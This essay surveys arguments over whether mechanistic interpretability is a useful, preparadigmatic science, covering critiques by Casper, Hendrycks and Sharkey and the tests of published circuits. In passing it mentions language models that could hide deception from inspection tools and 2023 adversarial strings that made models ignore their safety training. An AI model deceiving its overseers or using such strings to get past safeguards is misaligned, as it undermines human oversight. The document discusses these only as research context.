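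Toy models are defensible because they can make a phenomenon much easier to study, as when Elhage and colleagues studied superposition with five artificial features instead of in a language model. Some discoveries also didn't begin with an easy guess. Olah and colleagues found neurons in a full-sized image classifier that contrast patterned areas with smooth ones, and were puzzled by them at first. Both are good reasons to value the research, but they don't show that hypotheses become easier to find as models grow. Potts, a defender of the field, also advised it to study problems that matter, not only toy problems that show off a method.

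Casper concluded that automating the search for hypotheses was the only work on mechanistic interpretability that the AI safety community should prioritize. One commenter thought this too strict, arguing that people could keep contributing as long as the human labor grew much more slowly than the network, for example with the logarithm of its size. A network with a billion parameters would then take only one and a half times as much labor as one with a million. Casper's priorities were nearly the opposite of those of Olah, who hoped to avoid automation if possible.

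Even a complete list of features might not be readable. Casper's evidence comes from *adversarial examples*, inputs altered slightly to fool a network. In a photograph, the alteration can be too faint to see, and when exaggerated it looks like confetti. Casper described to Filan a 2019 experiment in which researchers altered photographs so that a network put them in a chosen wrong category, then relabeled each one with that category. To a person, nearly all the labels looked like mistakes. Yet a new network trained on these photographs could classify unaltered ones to a meaningful degree. The faint patterns must therefore contain real information about the categories, and networks can learn to use them.

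Filan replied that in mathematics a pattern can look random until someone finds a proof that explains it. Casper thought something similar might happen here if researchers described networks in different basic terms. Elhage and colleagues had allowed for this by declining to define features as properties humans understand. Tiny alterations of this kind are a more serious problem for Olah's hope of ruling out a behavior in every situation, since they regularly make networks do things nobody expected.

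### One standard for all methods

Casper insists that people should judge all kinds of methods by the same standard. A difficult and interesting method deserves no extra credit if an easy one does the same job. He wants benchmarks that measure whether a tool helps people predict how a network will handle new inputs, control the network by editing it, or replace it with a simpler program.

One of Casper's examples is feature visualization, which computes an image that excites a neuron as strongly as possible. A much simpler method is to look at the photographs that excite the neuron most. In 2020 Borowski and colleagues asked people to predict how neurons would respond to pictures, and those who had seen the photographs did better than those who had seen the computed images. A reader objected that a computed image can show which part of a photograph a neuron is responding to. Casper agreed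 that the technique was a useful addition to photographs, but he still thought the field would have done better to test it on tasks from the beginning.

The rule also applies to how people react to results. In 2023 researchers found strings of text that made leading language models ignore their safety training, and they did it without interpreting the models' internals. Charbel-Raphaël guessed that the AI safety community would "go wild" if interpretability researchers had achieved the same thing by studying circuits.

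Other people think a single standard would do damage. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability has overhead that black-box methods don't. If researchers judge both by the same score, the projects that survive will be the ones that score well, whether or not they produced any understanding. This is a good objection to cancelling every project that loses, but a less convincing one to running the comparison, and Shah had already recommended using tasks without expecting to win at them. A funder could run the same comparison every year to see whether the gap is closing.

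Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher and longtime critic of interpretability, judged the whole field by its record. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, describe a series of methods that caused excitement and then disappointed:

- *Saliency maps.* In a 2020 test, the maps barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random numbers, so they could hardly be showing what the network had learned.
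- *Neurons in BERT, a language model.* In 2021 researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most excited one neuron. With a different set of sentences, the pattern disappeared.
- *Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters.* After months of intensive work, DeepMind researchers found components involved in one task. A slight change in the task's format made those components perform worse, so they were at best part of the explanation.
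- *Sparse autoencoders.* They did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

Hendrycks and Hiscott write that a decade and a half of work and millions of dollars have produced "roughly nonexistent" returns. (Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* puts the money at tens of millions.) Their count includes work on saliency maps, which don't try to recover a network's algorithm and which Olah and Jermyn themselves criticized. By that count interpretability is no longer very young, but work on circuits in the sense of *Zoom In* was only about five years old in 2025. Potts used a similarly broad definition when he counted an image classifier from 2013 among the field's successes. A fair account has to use one definition for both the successes and the failures.

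Defenders can also point out that researchers discovered most of these failures by testing interpretability claims, as people in a healthy science should. Still, the BERT and Chinchilla explanations both fit the examples that had suggested them and then failed on new ones, as one would expect if Casper is right about selection.

The essay's two versions also differ on an important fact. The newsletter version opens with Google DeepMind lowering the priority of mechanistic interpretability. In the version on the website of AI Frontiers, which published the essay, DeepMind lowers the priority only of sparse autoencoders, a much smaller retreat.

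### Whether the work has an end in view

In an August 2023 post, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie grants that most mechanistic interpretability "isn't even aimed at being useful right now", and asks instead whether it could be useful in principle. He looks for an end state, a description of how the finished research would make AI safer, and finds none that satisfies him.

He objects to a complete list of features because individual features aren't dangerous on their own. A feature that responds to guns could belong to a dangerous system or to one that is good at recognizing guns. A model's awareness of its own situation probably consists of harmless parts, such as knowledge of the date, its location and what its user needs, and removing them would make the product worse. Translating the whole model into readable code would be no better, because people could improve such a program much more easily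 than a network, and that might be very dangerous.

The objection works well against looking through a list of labels for suspicious ones. Olah's more demanding idea was to show that no feature takes part in the forbidden behavior, which requires tracing how the features interact. Charbel-Raphaël thinks his objection still applies to a description in terms of circuits. The researcher Abram Demski, who read the post to see whether it would talk him out of working on interpretability, agreed that listing features was a poor plan. He was not persuaded by the complaint that existing work was unimpressive, since people "can just do better work", but he wanted everyone entering the field to read the post.

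Hendrycks and Hiscott have more general reasons to doubt that anyone could reach such an end state. They regard large models as complex systems, in which a huge number of parts interact weakly and the behavior of the whole doesn't follow in any simple way from the parts. Meteorologists, for example, don't forecast the weather by following molecules. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and they think it unlikely that anyone could explain its behavior in a paragraph, which takes up about a kilobyte, a billion times less. If a paragraph were enough, they argue, nobody would have needed such a large model.

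This argument holds for a one-paragraph explanation, but defenders had in mind something more like Olah's database. The essay's point about rare cases is harder to answer. A summary leaves out exceptions, and a model may use much of its size to handle them. Safety failures often happen in rare cases, so an account of a model's usual behavior could miss what safety researchers most need to know.

*The limited upside of interpretability* makes a similar argument from *computational irreducibility*, the idea that the only way to predict what some systems will do is to run them. An AI agent acting in the world may be such a system. Coarse models could still make reliable but limited predictions about it. But people who want to know whether an AI is deceiving them don't need to predict everything it will do, just as an engineer can show that a bridge will stand without predicting how each part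 of it vibrates.

The mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob made this reply more precise in *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, his answer to Charbel-Raphaël. He accepts that understanding models down to every neuron is neither likely nor desirable, and bases his argument on *scale separation*. An engineer can treat a bridge as rods and joints because the crystals in the steel affect the structure only through a few well-understood quantities, such as heat and strain. Networks may have similar levels, with induction heads near the bottom and the encoding of a chess position higher up. Deception would be a high-level behavior. If only a few such behaviors are active for each word a model produces, checking every word for deception might take little compute.

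Vaintrob offers this as a plausible story, not a prediction. By telling it, Vaintrob also concedes a good deal to Hendrycks and Hiscott, who want researchers to begin at the higher level. They recommend *representation engineering*, which Hendrycks helped to develop. Researchers using this method look for patterns of activity across many neurons and use them to monitor or change a model. To support this approach, Hendrycks and Hiscott cite the finding that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers.

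Researchers still disagree about whether anyone can trust the high-level patterns without studying the parts. Olah's dog-head probe, which finds a detector in a layer that doesn't contain one, suggests that this is risky. But a probe that is wrong about the mechanism may still correctly detect whether a dog is present, and that kind of accuracy could be enough for many safety purposes.

Vaintrob also addresses the worry that a model could hide deception so well that no tool would find it. Cryptography implies that such models can exist, but he doubts that ordinary training produces them. He compares the situation to software, where engineers can prove properties of many real programs even though no method works for every possible program.

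### Opportunity cost

A safety researcher who spends a year on circuits cannot spend it on something else. This makes interpretability harder to defend, because the research has to be worth more than whatever the same people would otherwise have done, even if it might be useful one day. The field's youth matters to this argument only because a young field may improve quickly.

Charbel-Raphaël thinks that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. The safety filter on the image generator Stable Diffusion compared a numerical summary of each image with a list of forbidden concepts and blocked the image if the match was too close. Researchers had found and removed neurons that made an image classifier biased, but the developers could instead have added the missing kinds of pictures to its training data. If DeepMind announced tomorrow that it had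 caught a language model deceiving people, he would expect it to have done so mostly through ordinary prompting.

He suggests that the people this would free up could work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, ways to keep models reasoning in readable English, and technical work that supports regulation. He also reports that interpretability places at SERI MATS, a research training program, were among the hardest to get, and that some rejected applicants lost their motivation.

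These examples support the argument for tasks people can already do, but not for tasks they may face later. The post quotes the safety researcher Evan Hubinger on how hard it is to detect deception with interpretability, but he replied that he thought the other methods were even harder. A deceptive model doesn't have to write down its deception in words that anyone can read. Potts had a similar worry about behavioral tests. If Hubinger and Potts are right, the simpler methods may work better only while the problems are easy.

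The argument also needs a case for the alternatives. When Ngo complained that the post mostly asserted their value, Charbel-Raphaël conceded that he hadn't yet made the positive case for work on governance and coordination. But he said that Ngo's comparison with electricity "proves too much", and that one can only choose between projects by examining their particular difficulties. Ngo answered that deep problems with quick feedback from reality were reason enough, and that a stricter test would have excluded almost all great science.

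Interpretability also competes with other basic science. A commenter on Charbel-Raphaël's post argued that people who want a principled understanding of deep learning should work on that directly. One mathematical theory, the *neural tangent kernel*, treats learning as a much simpler process in which the network's features hardly change. If the theory explained 80% of a model's behavior, interpretability could help explain the other 20%. Researchers would then know which observations were surprising, instead of collecting them at random.

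Another commenter replied that interpretability had already found something such theories should explain. A network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello develops an internal model of the board, and most current theories give no reason to expect this. The exchange suggests that the two kinds of research need each other, so the choice between them is less stark than the choice between either one and work on regulation.

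The organizer of ARENA's most recent round also replied to Charbel-Raphaël's evidence that interpretability was crowding out other work. The organizer said that the round's final projects were meant to teach engineering and teamwork, and didn't have to be about safety. Participants often picked mechanistic interpretability because they had spent time around people who worked on it. This partly supports Charbel-Raphaël's broader worry, because people who choose a subject this way probably haven't compared it with the alternatives.

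### A dispute over shares

Few of the critics wanted the research to stop, and several defenders thought it was attracting too many people.

| Who | What they would keep | What they would change |
|---|---|---|
| Casper | Exploratory research, as a continuing priority | A larger share for engineering and automation |
| Charbel-Raphaël | A "non-zero amount" of researchers | Fewer newcomers, and more work on governance and other safety methods |
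| Hendrycks and Hiscott | Some exploration | Fewer resources, and safety plans that assume it will fail |
| Ngo | Interpretability as the best bet for understanding deep learning | Probably less weight on it among junior researchers |
| Vaintrob | "Some amount" of fundamental research | Nothing in particular; he claims no priority for it over other safety work |

Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, is a moderate defender of the field. He told Rob Wiblin that it was probably too popular compared with other alignment research, but that it still needed people. Casper, Nanda and several Anthropic researchers co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) with many others, so they agree on a list of things to work on despite their disagreement.

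Vaintrob's reply shows how little the moderates disagree. He set out to refute the claim that interpretability won't noticeably help in the vast majority of possible futures, which required only one story with a reasonable chance of coming true. He said none of his stories was more than 50% likely. He was most sympathetic to the worry about time, and thought it very likely that strange and powerful AI would arrive before researchers had even crude tools for looking inside a model and tracking deception. Charbel-Raphaël could accept all of this without giving up his view that half the people in the field should work on something else.

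Hendrycks and Hiscott disagree with the defenders more than the others do, since planning for interpretability to fail means paying for other safeguards now. A government or company that plans this way could still fund some interpretability in case it succeeds. These positions don't settle how much funding interpretability should get, because "lion's share", "overweighting" and "non-zero" each fit a wide range of budgets. To choose among those budgets, funders would need to estimate what one more researcher would add in interpretability and what the same person would add elsewhere.

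## Whether the field was preparadigmatic at all

Casper and Olah wanted different things from interpretability, but both described it as preparadigmatic. In June 2025 Lee Sharkey, who led the paper *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argued that it never had been. His essay *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, based on a talk at Google DeepMind, traces nearly all of the field's concepts, methods and standards to computational neuroscience and connectionism. Computational neuroscientists study how brains process information, and connectionists explain thinking by networks of simple units. If Sharkey is right, the field's youth is a weaker excuse for its thin results, because its main ideas are decades old.

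### What the field inherited

Sharkey's list of inherited items covers everything that his definition of a paradigm requires:

- *Concepts.* Networks represent things. A representation can be spread over many neurons, several representations can be added together in the same neurons, and abstract representations build on less abstract ones.
- *Methods.* In 1959 Hubel and Wiesel worked out what single neurons do by looking for whatever excited them most, as interpretability researchers do with photographs. Neuroscientists burn, cool or stimulate brain tissue to see what changes, and interpretability researchers delete or alter activations. Sparse coding, the idea behind sparse autoencoders, dates from 1996.
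- *Standards.* In both fields, researchers can make a name by finding a neuron with a striking role. Neuroscientists reported a "Jennifer Aniston" neuron in 2005, and interpretability researchers reported a "Donald Trump" neuron in 2021.

*Zoom In*, the essay that compared interpretability with Kuhn's preparadigmatic fields, partly supports him. Olah and colleagues took several of their arguments about curve detectors from visual neuroscience, and thought their arguments together met that field's standards of evidence. They also thanked neuroscientists for pointing out weaknesses in their methods. Yet they wrote that interpretability researchers didn't agree on what to study or how. Both could be true if a small group had adopted neuroscience's standards and most other researchers hadn't.

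A commenter with a background in neuroscience thought some of the parallels were superficial. Researchers in almost every experimental science remove or boost something and watch what happens, so deleting parts of a network isn't specific to neuroscience. Many of the concepts also date from a time when neuroscience, psychology and AI were less separate than they are now.

A more serious difficulty is that Kuhn's term concerns whether researchers agree, and researchers who inherit all their tools can still disagree about what counts as success. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) finds that many people in the field share assumptions about features and circuits, including that circuits carry out algorithms people can partly understand. But it also calls mechanistic interpretability "largely a qualitative science", which relies more on human judgment than on mathematical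 principles. So researchers seem to share a rough picture of what is inside a network but lack a firm standard for judging whether a description of it is correct.

It isn't clear whose agreement matters. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four uses of the word "mechanistic". The strictest requires a claim about causes, and the loosest covers all interpretability research. They also describe how the mechanistic community formed separately from an older community that studied the insides of language models. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), the older community was at first mostly unaware of the mechanistic work, and the two clashed when they met. Mechanistic researchers later adopted probing, a method others had used long before. Two groups with separate literatures on much the same subject look a little like Kuhn's rival schools, which supports the label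 "preparadigmatic". But the older group's existence also suggests that the subject is older than the name "mechanistic interpretability".

Sharkey concedes much of this. He calls his argument "vague and handwavy" and thinks it is a matter of perspective whether interpretability belongs to neuroscience or to machine learning. He says that if it belongs to machine learning, it could very validly count as preparadigmatic, because it has had to fight for recognition and for an agreed body of facts and methods.

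### Two waves and a crisis

Within the inherited paradigm, Sharkey sees smaller paradigms that he calls "waves". The first ran from about 2012 to 2021. Many people then doubted that neural networks contained any structure a person could understand, so finding some was a contribution in itself. Polysemantic neurons brought this wave to a crisis. Neuroscientists had known of similar neurons, under the name "mixed selectivity", since perhaps 1998. Sharkey thinks the crisis arose partly because interpretability researchers had failed to import this idea.

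The second wave began in 2022 with *Toy Models of Superposition* and went on to sparse autoencoders. Researchers solved some of the puzzles that followed. For example, they found ways to reduce *shrinkage*, the tendency of autoencoders to underestimate how active a feature is. But Sharkey lists others that remain unsolved or have only partial solutions, some of which conflict:

- Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature.
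- Some features seem to need several dimensions, and there is no general way to tell where such a feature begins and ends.
- The theory doesn't explain why features lie where they do in relation to each other.
- Small dictionaries miss features, while the features in large ones turn out not to be basic units.
- Features split, and absorb one another, as dictionaries grow.
- It is unclear what it means for one representation to span several layers or other parts of a network.
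- Sparse autoencoders have had mixed results on downstream tasks.

In *feature splitting*, a feature in a small dictionary divides into more specific features in a larger one. Suppose a small dictionary has one direction for dogs and another for curly hair, and describes a poodle by using both. A larger dictionary can include a poodle direction and use that alone. Because training rewards an autoencoder for using few directions at a time, the dog feature will tend to split into poodles, terriers and so on. The number of features a researcher finds therefore depends on the dictionary size the researcher chose. In a related problem, *feature absorption*, the larger dictionary keeps a general dog direction, but only the poodle direction activates for poodles. Somebody using the dog direction to detect dogs would miss every poodle. Sharkey concludes that researchers probably shouldn't be optimizing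 for sparsity.

To say which dictionary was right, researchers would need to know what a feature is. *Zoom In*'s glossary defines a feature as a function that gives one number for each input. But researchers have found that language models can arrange the days of the week in a circle, which spans two dimensions. One could call this a single two-dimensional feature, two features, or seven. Sharkey suspects that many of the field's other confusions come from the missing definition. Olah hopes to rule out a behavior by going through a complete list of features, but nobody can tell whether the list is complete without knowing what counts as a feature.

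According to Sharkey, a set of negative results on sparse autoencoders finally pushed the second wave into its own crisis in 2025. He adds that a crisis doesn't require everyone to be unhappy, and that good work continued within the old approach.

This history fits Kuhn's pattern rather neatly, partly because Sharkey has made the pattern more flexible. If a few years of shared habits in a subfield count as a small paradigm, then most groups of researchers who read each other's papers have one, and we learn little about a field from being told that it is not preparadigmatic. The list of anomalies is more valuable than the division into waves, since a reader can check each anomaly without accepting that division.

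Sharkey points to *parameter decomposition*, which his team has helped to develop, as a possible third wave. Researchers using it split a network's weights, instead of its activations, into components that add up exactly to the original weights. They try to make each component as simple as possible and to need as few as possible for any one input. If one component stores the fact that the sky is blue, they should be able to remove it without changing the output on inputs unrelated to the sky. These components are the network's *mechanisms*, and a feature is whatever property of the input activates one.

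In theory this would limit splitting, because the components have to add up to a fixed set of weights, whereas an autoencoder's dictionary can be as large as the researcher likes. Sharkey stresses that the methods were not yet scalable or robust enough to test this convincingly. One commenter wondered whether researchers would end up with many small components they could explain and a large one they couldn't.

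### No paradigm, or a bad one

Adam Shai, another researcher, agreed with much of the essay but doubted that parameter decomposition was very different from what came before. He replaced "parameter" with "activation" in some of Sharkey's sentences about the method and showed that they described the existing approach about as well. Sharkey replied that he had never called the method a new paradigm, or even a new wave. He expected it to resemble the old ideas, since he and his colleagues had designed it to solve the problems with those ideas.

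Shai also asked what a typical researcher should do differently if the field has a poor paradigm rather than no paradigm. He suspected that when people call interpretability preparadigmatic, they mostly mean that its paradigm isn't good. Sharkey answered that he was "not actually sure if this is very action-relevant". He thought interpretability researchers might have saved some time by knowing more neuroscience, but not a huge amount.

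A commenter called TsviBT asked what word should replace "preparadigmatic" for a field with no remotely satisfactory paradigm for the parts that matter. Another commenter suggested saying that it "lacks good paradigms". TsviBT wanted a single word, because fields in this state share features that affect how people should do research and build up the field. The other commenter asked what that added. The participants mostly agreed about the condition of the field but not about what to call it.

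The person who suggested "lacks good paradigms" had used the phrase as the title of a 2024 post, which gave each of three candidate paradigms a score out of five. The scores are one person's rough judgments, but the post supports them with specific complaints.

| Candidate | Support | Generality | Use as a basis for further work | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical description of a transformer as a sum of simpler circuits | 4.5 | 5 | 5 | Too low-level |
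| Networks represent features as directions | 3 | 2 | 2 | Explains findings mostly in hindsight |
| Superposition | 3 | 4 | 5 | Rival explanations remain open |

The post likens the first candidate to an organism's chemistry, which someone could describe completely without learning whether the organism has goals. The second is hard to test. If researchers look for a direction that represents a concept and don't find one, the network may represent the concept in another way, or they may have used a poor dataset.

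According to the post, superposition is probably right, but the success of sparse autoencoders is weaker evidence for it than it seems. If animals differed only in leg and tail length and came in three species, an autoencoder might learn one direction per species. Each direction would be easy to label, but the autoencoder would have sorted the animals into groups without finding the two lengths that distinguish them.

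The post also uses a thought experiment to show how much researchers depend on having the right concepts. Suppose a network contains a feature that tracks entropy, a physical measure of disorder, and the researcher studying it has never heard of entropy. The feature is more active when a system gets warmer, and also when two gases mix. The researcher would probably decide that the feature was polysemantic. More data wouldn't help much, since it would only add to the list of apparently unrelated things that activate the feature.

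### The microprocessor experiment

The strongest evidence in the 2024 post comes from *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017), which tested whether standard methods for studying brains would reveal how a simple computer chip works. Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I, because engineers understand it completely. Others had already photographed the chip and reconstructed its wiring, so Jonas and Kording could simulate all 3,510 transistors, record everything and alter any part of it. They had the simulated chip start three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, which they treated like an animal's behaviors.

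They first damaged the transistors one at a time, by forcing each to stay on, and checked whether a game still drew its first picture.

| Games that failed | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

The 186 transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, and none is specialized for a game. A neuroscientist might still conclude that some of them are "Donkey Kong transistors". A different set of games would probably have produced a different list.

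Other methods also produced orderly results that explained little. Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, but the five that Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting it. Activity averaged within regions had brain-like rhythms, but these were only side effects of the computation. An analysis of how regions influenced one another identified some connections correctly but missed the influence of one register, a small store for a number, on others.

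When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some of these matched real signals, including the chip's clock. Still, nobody could have worked out from them how the chip reads an instruction and carries it out. (They chose the number six by hand because it gave the most interpretable patterns. That is a reasonable choice for a demonstration, but it is also the kind of freedom that lets researchers find what they want.)

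The experiment is relevant to Sharkey's argument because interpretability researchers, like Jonas and Kording, can record everything in the system they study and change any part of it. Neuroscientists can blame slow progress on how hard it is to experiment on brains, and Sharkey says much the same of computational neuroscience, but people who study artificial networks don't have this excuse. Shai took their limited progress as weak evidence that the inherited framework is wrong. Sharkey thought the current ideas were probably closer to the right ones than Shai did.

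The chip is an imperfect stand-in, though. Jonas and Kording warn against generalizing too freely from processors to brains, and they only watched the games start up. They say the damage experiments would have been more meaningful if they could have controlled exactly which code was running. Interpretability researchers have more control because they can design inputs to isolate a single behavior.

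The inherited methods have also done better elsewhere. Jonas and Kording accept the ability to replace a part with an artificial one as one sign of understanding. Olah and colleagues came close to this when they set the weights of a curve detector by hand. But a person can guess that an image classifier will detect curves. Jonas and Kording point out that testing a guess about a system's structure is fairly easy, and that if the brain isn't simple, people may never guess correctly. Casper later made a similar complaint about research on toy tasks.

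Jonas and Kording say that cleaner experiments and better data analysis would have helped them understand the chip, but that better theories would most obviously have helped. If they had known that processors contain circuits for adding, they could have looked for one.

### What the label can justify

If interpretability was preparadigmatic in 2022, a low score for one of its methods would have been hard to interpret, as Olah and Jermyn argued in their essay for the Transformer Circuits Thread. But that would not excuse researchers from testing their claims. Olah and colleagues invoked Kuhn and asked for falsifiable claims in the same passage of *Zoom In*. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) goes further and includes falsifiability in its definition of the field.

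The label also doesn't give funders a reason to be patient unless they believe that a paradigm is coming, preferably soon enough to be useful. Kuhn's account doesn't imply that one will come, and optics had none until Newton. Olah and colleagues agreed with Kuhn that researchers without a paradigm struggle to be productive, and they wrote that this is not "a desirable state". The label therefore mainly gives funders reason to expect slow progress. They could respond by paying for work that might produce a paradigm, but they could equally spend the money elsewhere until somebody else has produced one.

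Olah and colleagues also group fields that have never had a paradigm with fields whose paradigm has been weakened by a crisis. In that sense, interpretability could have lacked a working paradigm both in 2020, as they thought, and in 2025, as Sharkey thinks. Sharkey's history mainly weakens the defense that the field is young. A young field may have few results because few people have worked on it for long. But if interpretability is in its second crisis and relies on methods that neuroscientists have used for decades, there is more reason to suspect that the methods don't suit the problem.

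But the case for conceptual work may become stronger. If the methods are at fault, applying them to more models won't help much, and somebody has to work out what a feature or a mechanism is. Researchers in a crisis also know which anomalies a new theory should resolve, which is an advantage over researchers who have never had a paradigm. A funder could ask whether parameter decomposition finds the same mechanisms when researchers allow it more components, or whether the mechanisms split as features do. This argument favors new theory over more small improvements to sparse autoencoders, but it doesn't support exploration that isn't aimed at a specific problem.

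Researchers can test interpretability methods without a settled theory. Jonas and Kording recommend trying methods on systems whose workings are already known, to see whether the methods find those workings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes how psychologists responded when many of their published findings turned out to be false positives. They began to register their plans before collecting data, increased the statistical power of their studies and corrected for testing many hypotheses at once. The paper argues that interpretability researchers can build safeguards of their own.

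*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) judges four families of methods by whether their results are falsifiable, reproducible and useful for prediction. None meets all three standards. Probing does well on reproducibility, but sparse autoencoders fail that standard. Researchers can test reproducibility before they agree on what a feature is, by training an autoencoder twice on the same activations and comparing the two dictionaries.

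## Whether the defense can be proved wrong

Refuting the defense of interpretability as an early science would require showing that the field will never become useful. Training an autoencoder twice can't show that, though it can show that a particular result is unreliable. The defense is hard to refute partly because people make claims about interpretability that vary widely in scope.

| Claim | Example | What would contradict it |
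|---|---|---|
| About one circuit | These weights make the network detect curves | Someone edits the weights, and the network doesn't change as predicted |
| About networks in general | Different networks learn similar features | Researchers compare many networks and find mostly unrelated features |
| About the whole programme | Interpretability will one day give people a useful understanding of large models | Nothing, unless somebody adds a date |

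Olah and colleagues were referring to individual circuits when they called circuits "very much falsifiable". One of their circuits recognizes dog heads. Two mirrored pathways run through three layers of InceptionV1, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, and inhibit each other at every step. Later neurons respond to heads facing either way. If this is right, deleting the inhibiting weights should make the neurons for left-facing heads respond more to right-facing heads. Deleting the whole pathway for left-facing heads would be a less decisive test, because Olah and colleagues also found more direct connections from parts of the head to the later neurons.

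The philosopher Karl Popper explained in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) why claims like the one about the whole programme are different. A single white raven disproves the statement that all ravens are black. Finding black ravens, however many, can't disprove the statement that a white raven exists, because there could always be one where nobody has looked. The promise that interpretability will one day be useful is like the second statement, because it could still come true after any number of years without a payoff.

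An existence claim becomes testable when someone says where to look. In the early 1920s, Bohr's theory of the atom implied that the missing element 72 would resemble zirconium. Chemists found the element, hafnium, in zirconium ores, but if they had searched those ores thoroughly and found nothing, they would have had a reason to doubt the theory. To test the claim that interpretability will be useful, somebody has to supply a date and a definition of "useful". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has set a target for 2027, and Casper has attached dates to some of his predictions. Ngo's version of the defense is harder to test, because if nobody can describe the uses beforehand, we can't say what it would mean for them not to appear.

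The opposite claim, that interpretability will never be useful, is easier to refute, since one clear success would be enough. Critics usually make weaker claims, which can also be tested. Charbel-Raphaël later reviewed his 2023 post and marked how likely he thought each claim was to have been right. He wrote that sparse autoencoders had worked better than he expected, so he had been too confident that a complete list of features was infeasible. He also thought it was now "a little bit too strong" to say that auditing a model for deception was out of reach.

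A promise with no deadline can still be reasonable. "Someone will find a cure for Alzheimer's disease" has no deadline either, and people fund that research. But funders can't wait for such a promise to be proved wrong, so the evidence has to come from smaller claims that can be tested and proved wrong.

### Tests of six published circuits

Researchers have tested several well-known circuits more strictly than their discoverers did. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) worked out what properties an ideal circuit should have and checked six published circuits for them. These circuits have larger parts than those in InceptionV1. Each part is either a whole layer of neurons or an attention head, a component that moves information between positions in a text.

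A circuit's parts normally also take input from the rest of the network, so researchers have to replace that input to test the circuit on its own. In one of the tasks, the small language model GPT-2 receives the text "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" and should continue with a number above 73. To test the circuit for this task, researchers also run the model on the same sentence with 1901 as the first year, so that almost any two-digit number would fit. They use the activations from this second run wherever the circuit would have received input from outside.

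Shi and colleagues devised three strict tests:

- *Equivalence.* On random examples, the circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often. The test tolerates a split of up to 60 to 40.
- *Independence.* After researchers remove the circuit, the remaining network's scores should have no statistical relation to the full model's scores.
- *Minimality.* Every connection in the circuit should matter. The researchers added random paths to the circuit, assumed that these were useless, and looked for original connections that mattered no more than the added ones.

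Two of the six circuits were known in advance because researchers had compiled short programs into the weights of a network. The other four came from trained networks.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a sequence (compiled) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Computing how common a symbol is (compiled) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Repeating an earlier pattern (induction) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
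| Completing the documentation of a Python function | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Working out who received something | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits that failed every test come from GPT-2, while the induction and Python circuits come from toy networks. This is what we would expect if Casper is right that success on toy problems is weak evidence about larger models, though four circuits are too few to show that he is.

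All four discovered circuits did much better on more forgiving tests. The two from GPT-2 reproduced the model's behavior better than random circuits containing 90% of the model, and the two from toy networks did better than random circuits containing 30%. So the discovered circuits included parts that matter for the task, but also parts that don't. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections from the circuit for years, and about a fifth from the one for recipients, without making either less faithful to the model.

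Researchers often show that a circuit matters by removing it and measuring the damage, but one result casts doubt on this test. In GPT-2, removing a circuit did more damage than removing the entire model when the researchers took the replacement activations from an altered sentence, but not when they set the activations to zero. The damage evidently depends partly on the choice of replacement, so Shi and colleagues concluded that this test isn't enough to judge a circuit.

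The researchers' own tests also have weaknesses. A circuit passes the equivalence or independence test if they find no significant discrepancy, but they didn't measure how often the tests would miss a real one. They also report that the circuits are not robust to changes in the experimental setup.

The parts of this GPT-2 circuit do matter far more than most others, but the claim that the circuit is how the model does the task is false if taken strictly. Defenders can fairly point out that the field made claims precise enough for other people to refute. This refutation doesn't count against the programme as a whole, though, because researchers can respond to a failed circuit by looking for a better one.

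### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict emotional situations. The analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some came out positive by chance.

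*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar results from AI. Researchers have used saliency maps, probes, sparse autoencoders and searches for circuits to produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The paper adds a small demonstration, in which researchers gave the language model BERT random weights, fed it 300 film reviews and trained a simple probe on the activations. The probe could tell favorable reviews from unfavorable ones with some success, because even a random network passes on some information about the words it receives. A successful probe is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned anything about sentiment.

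One safeguard that takes little effort is to apply the same method to a copy of the network with random weights and count only what exceeds the result for the copy. According to the paper, this eliminates some false discoveries made with probes and makes many other effects much smaller. The paper calls this test "a very low bar", and some of the field's best evidence should pass it easily. For example, nobody would expect random weights between two neurons to trace a curve.

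The paper attributes most of these failures to a deeper problem, which is that many questions in interpretability are not *identifiable*, meaning that the possible observations don't single out one answer. Suppose a network has two routes, A and B, and either is sufficient for some task. One researcher deletes everything except A, sees that the network still does the task, and reports that A is the mechanism. Another does the same with B. Both accounts pass their tests, but they contradict each other. To expose the mistake, someone has to delete only A and see that the network still does the task. Networks do contain such spare routes. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues removed components that had seemed important and found that the behavior persisted, which they called the "hydra effect".

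To make a question identifiable, the paper proposes that researchers fix three things beforehand:

- the set of questions that an explanation must answer, and how much weight each has (μ)
- the kinds of explanation they will consider, such as circuits of a certain size
- a measure D of the difference between the explanation's answer and the network's real behavior

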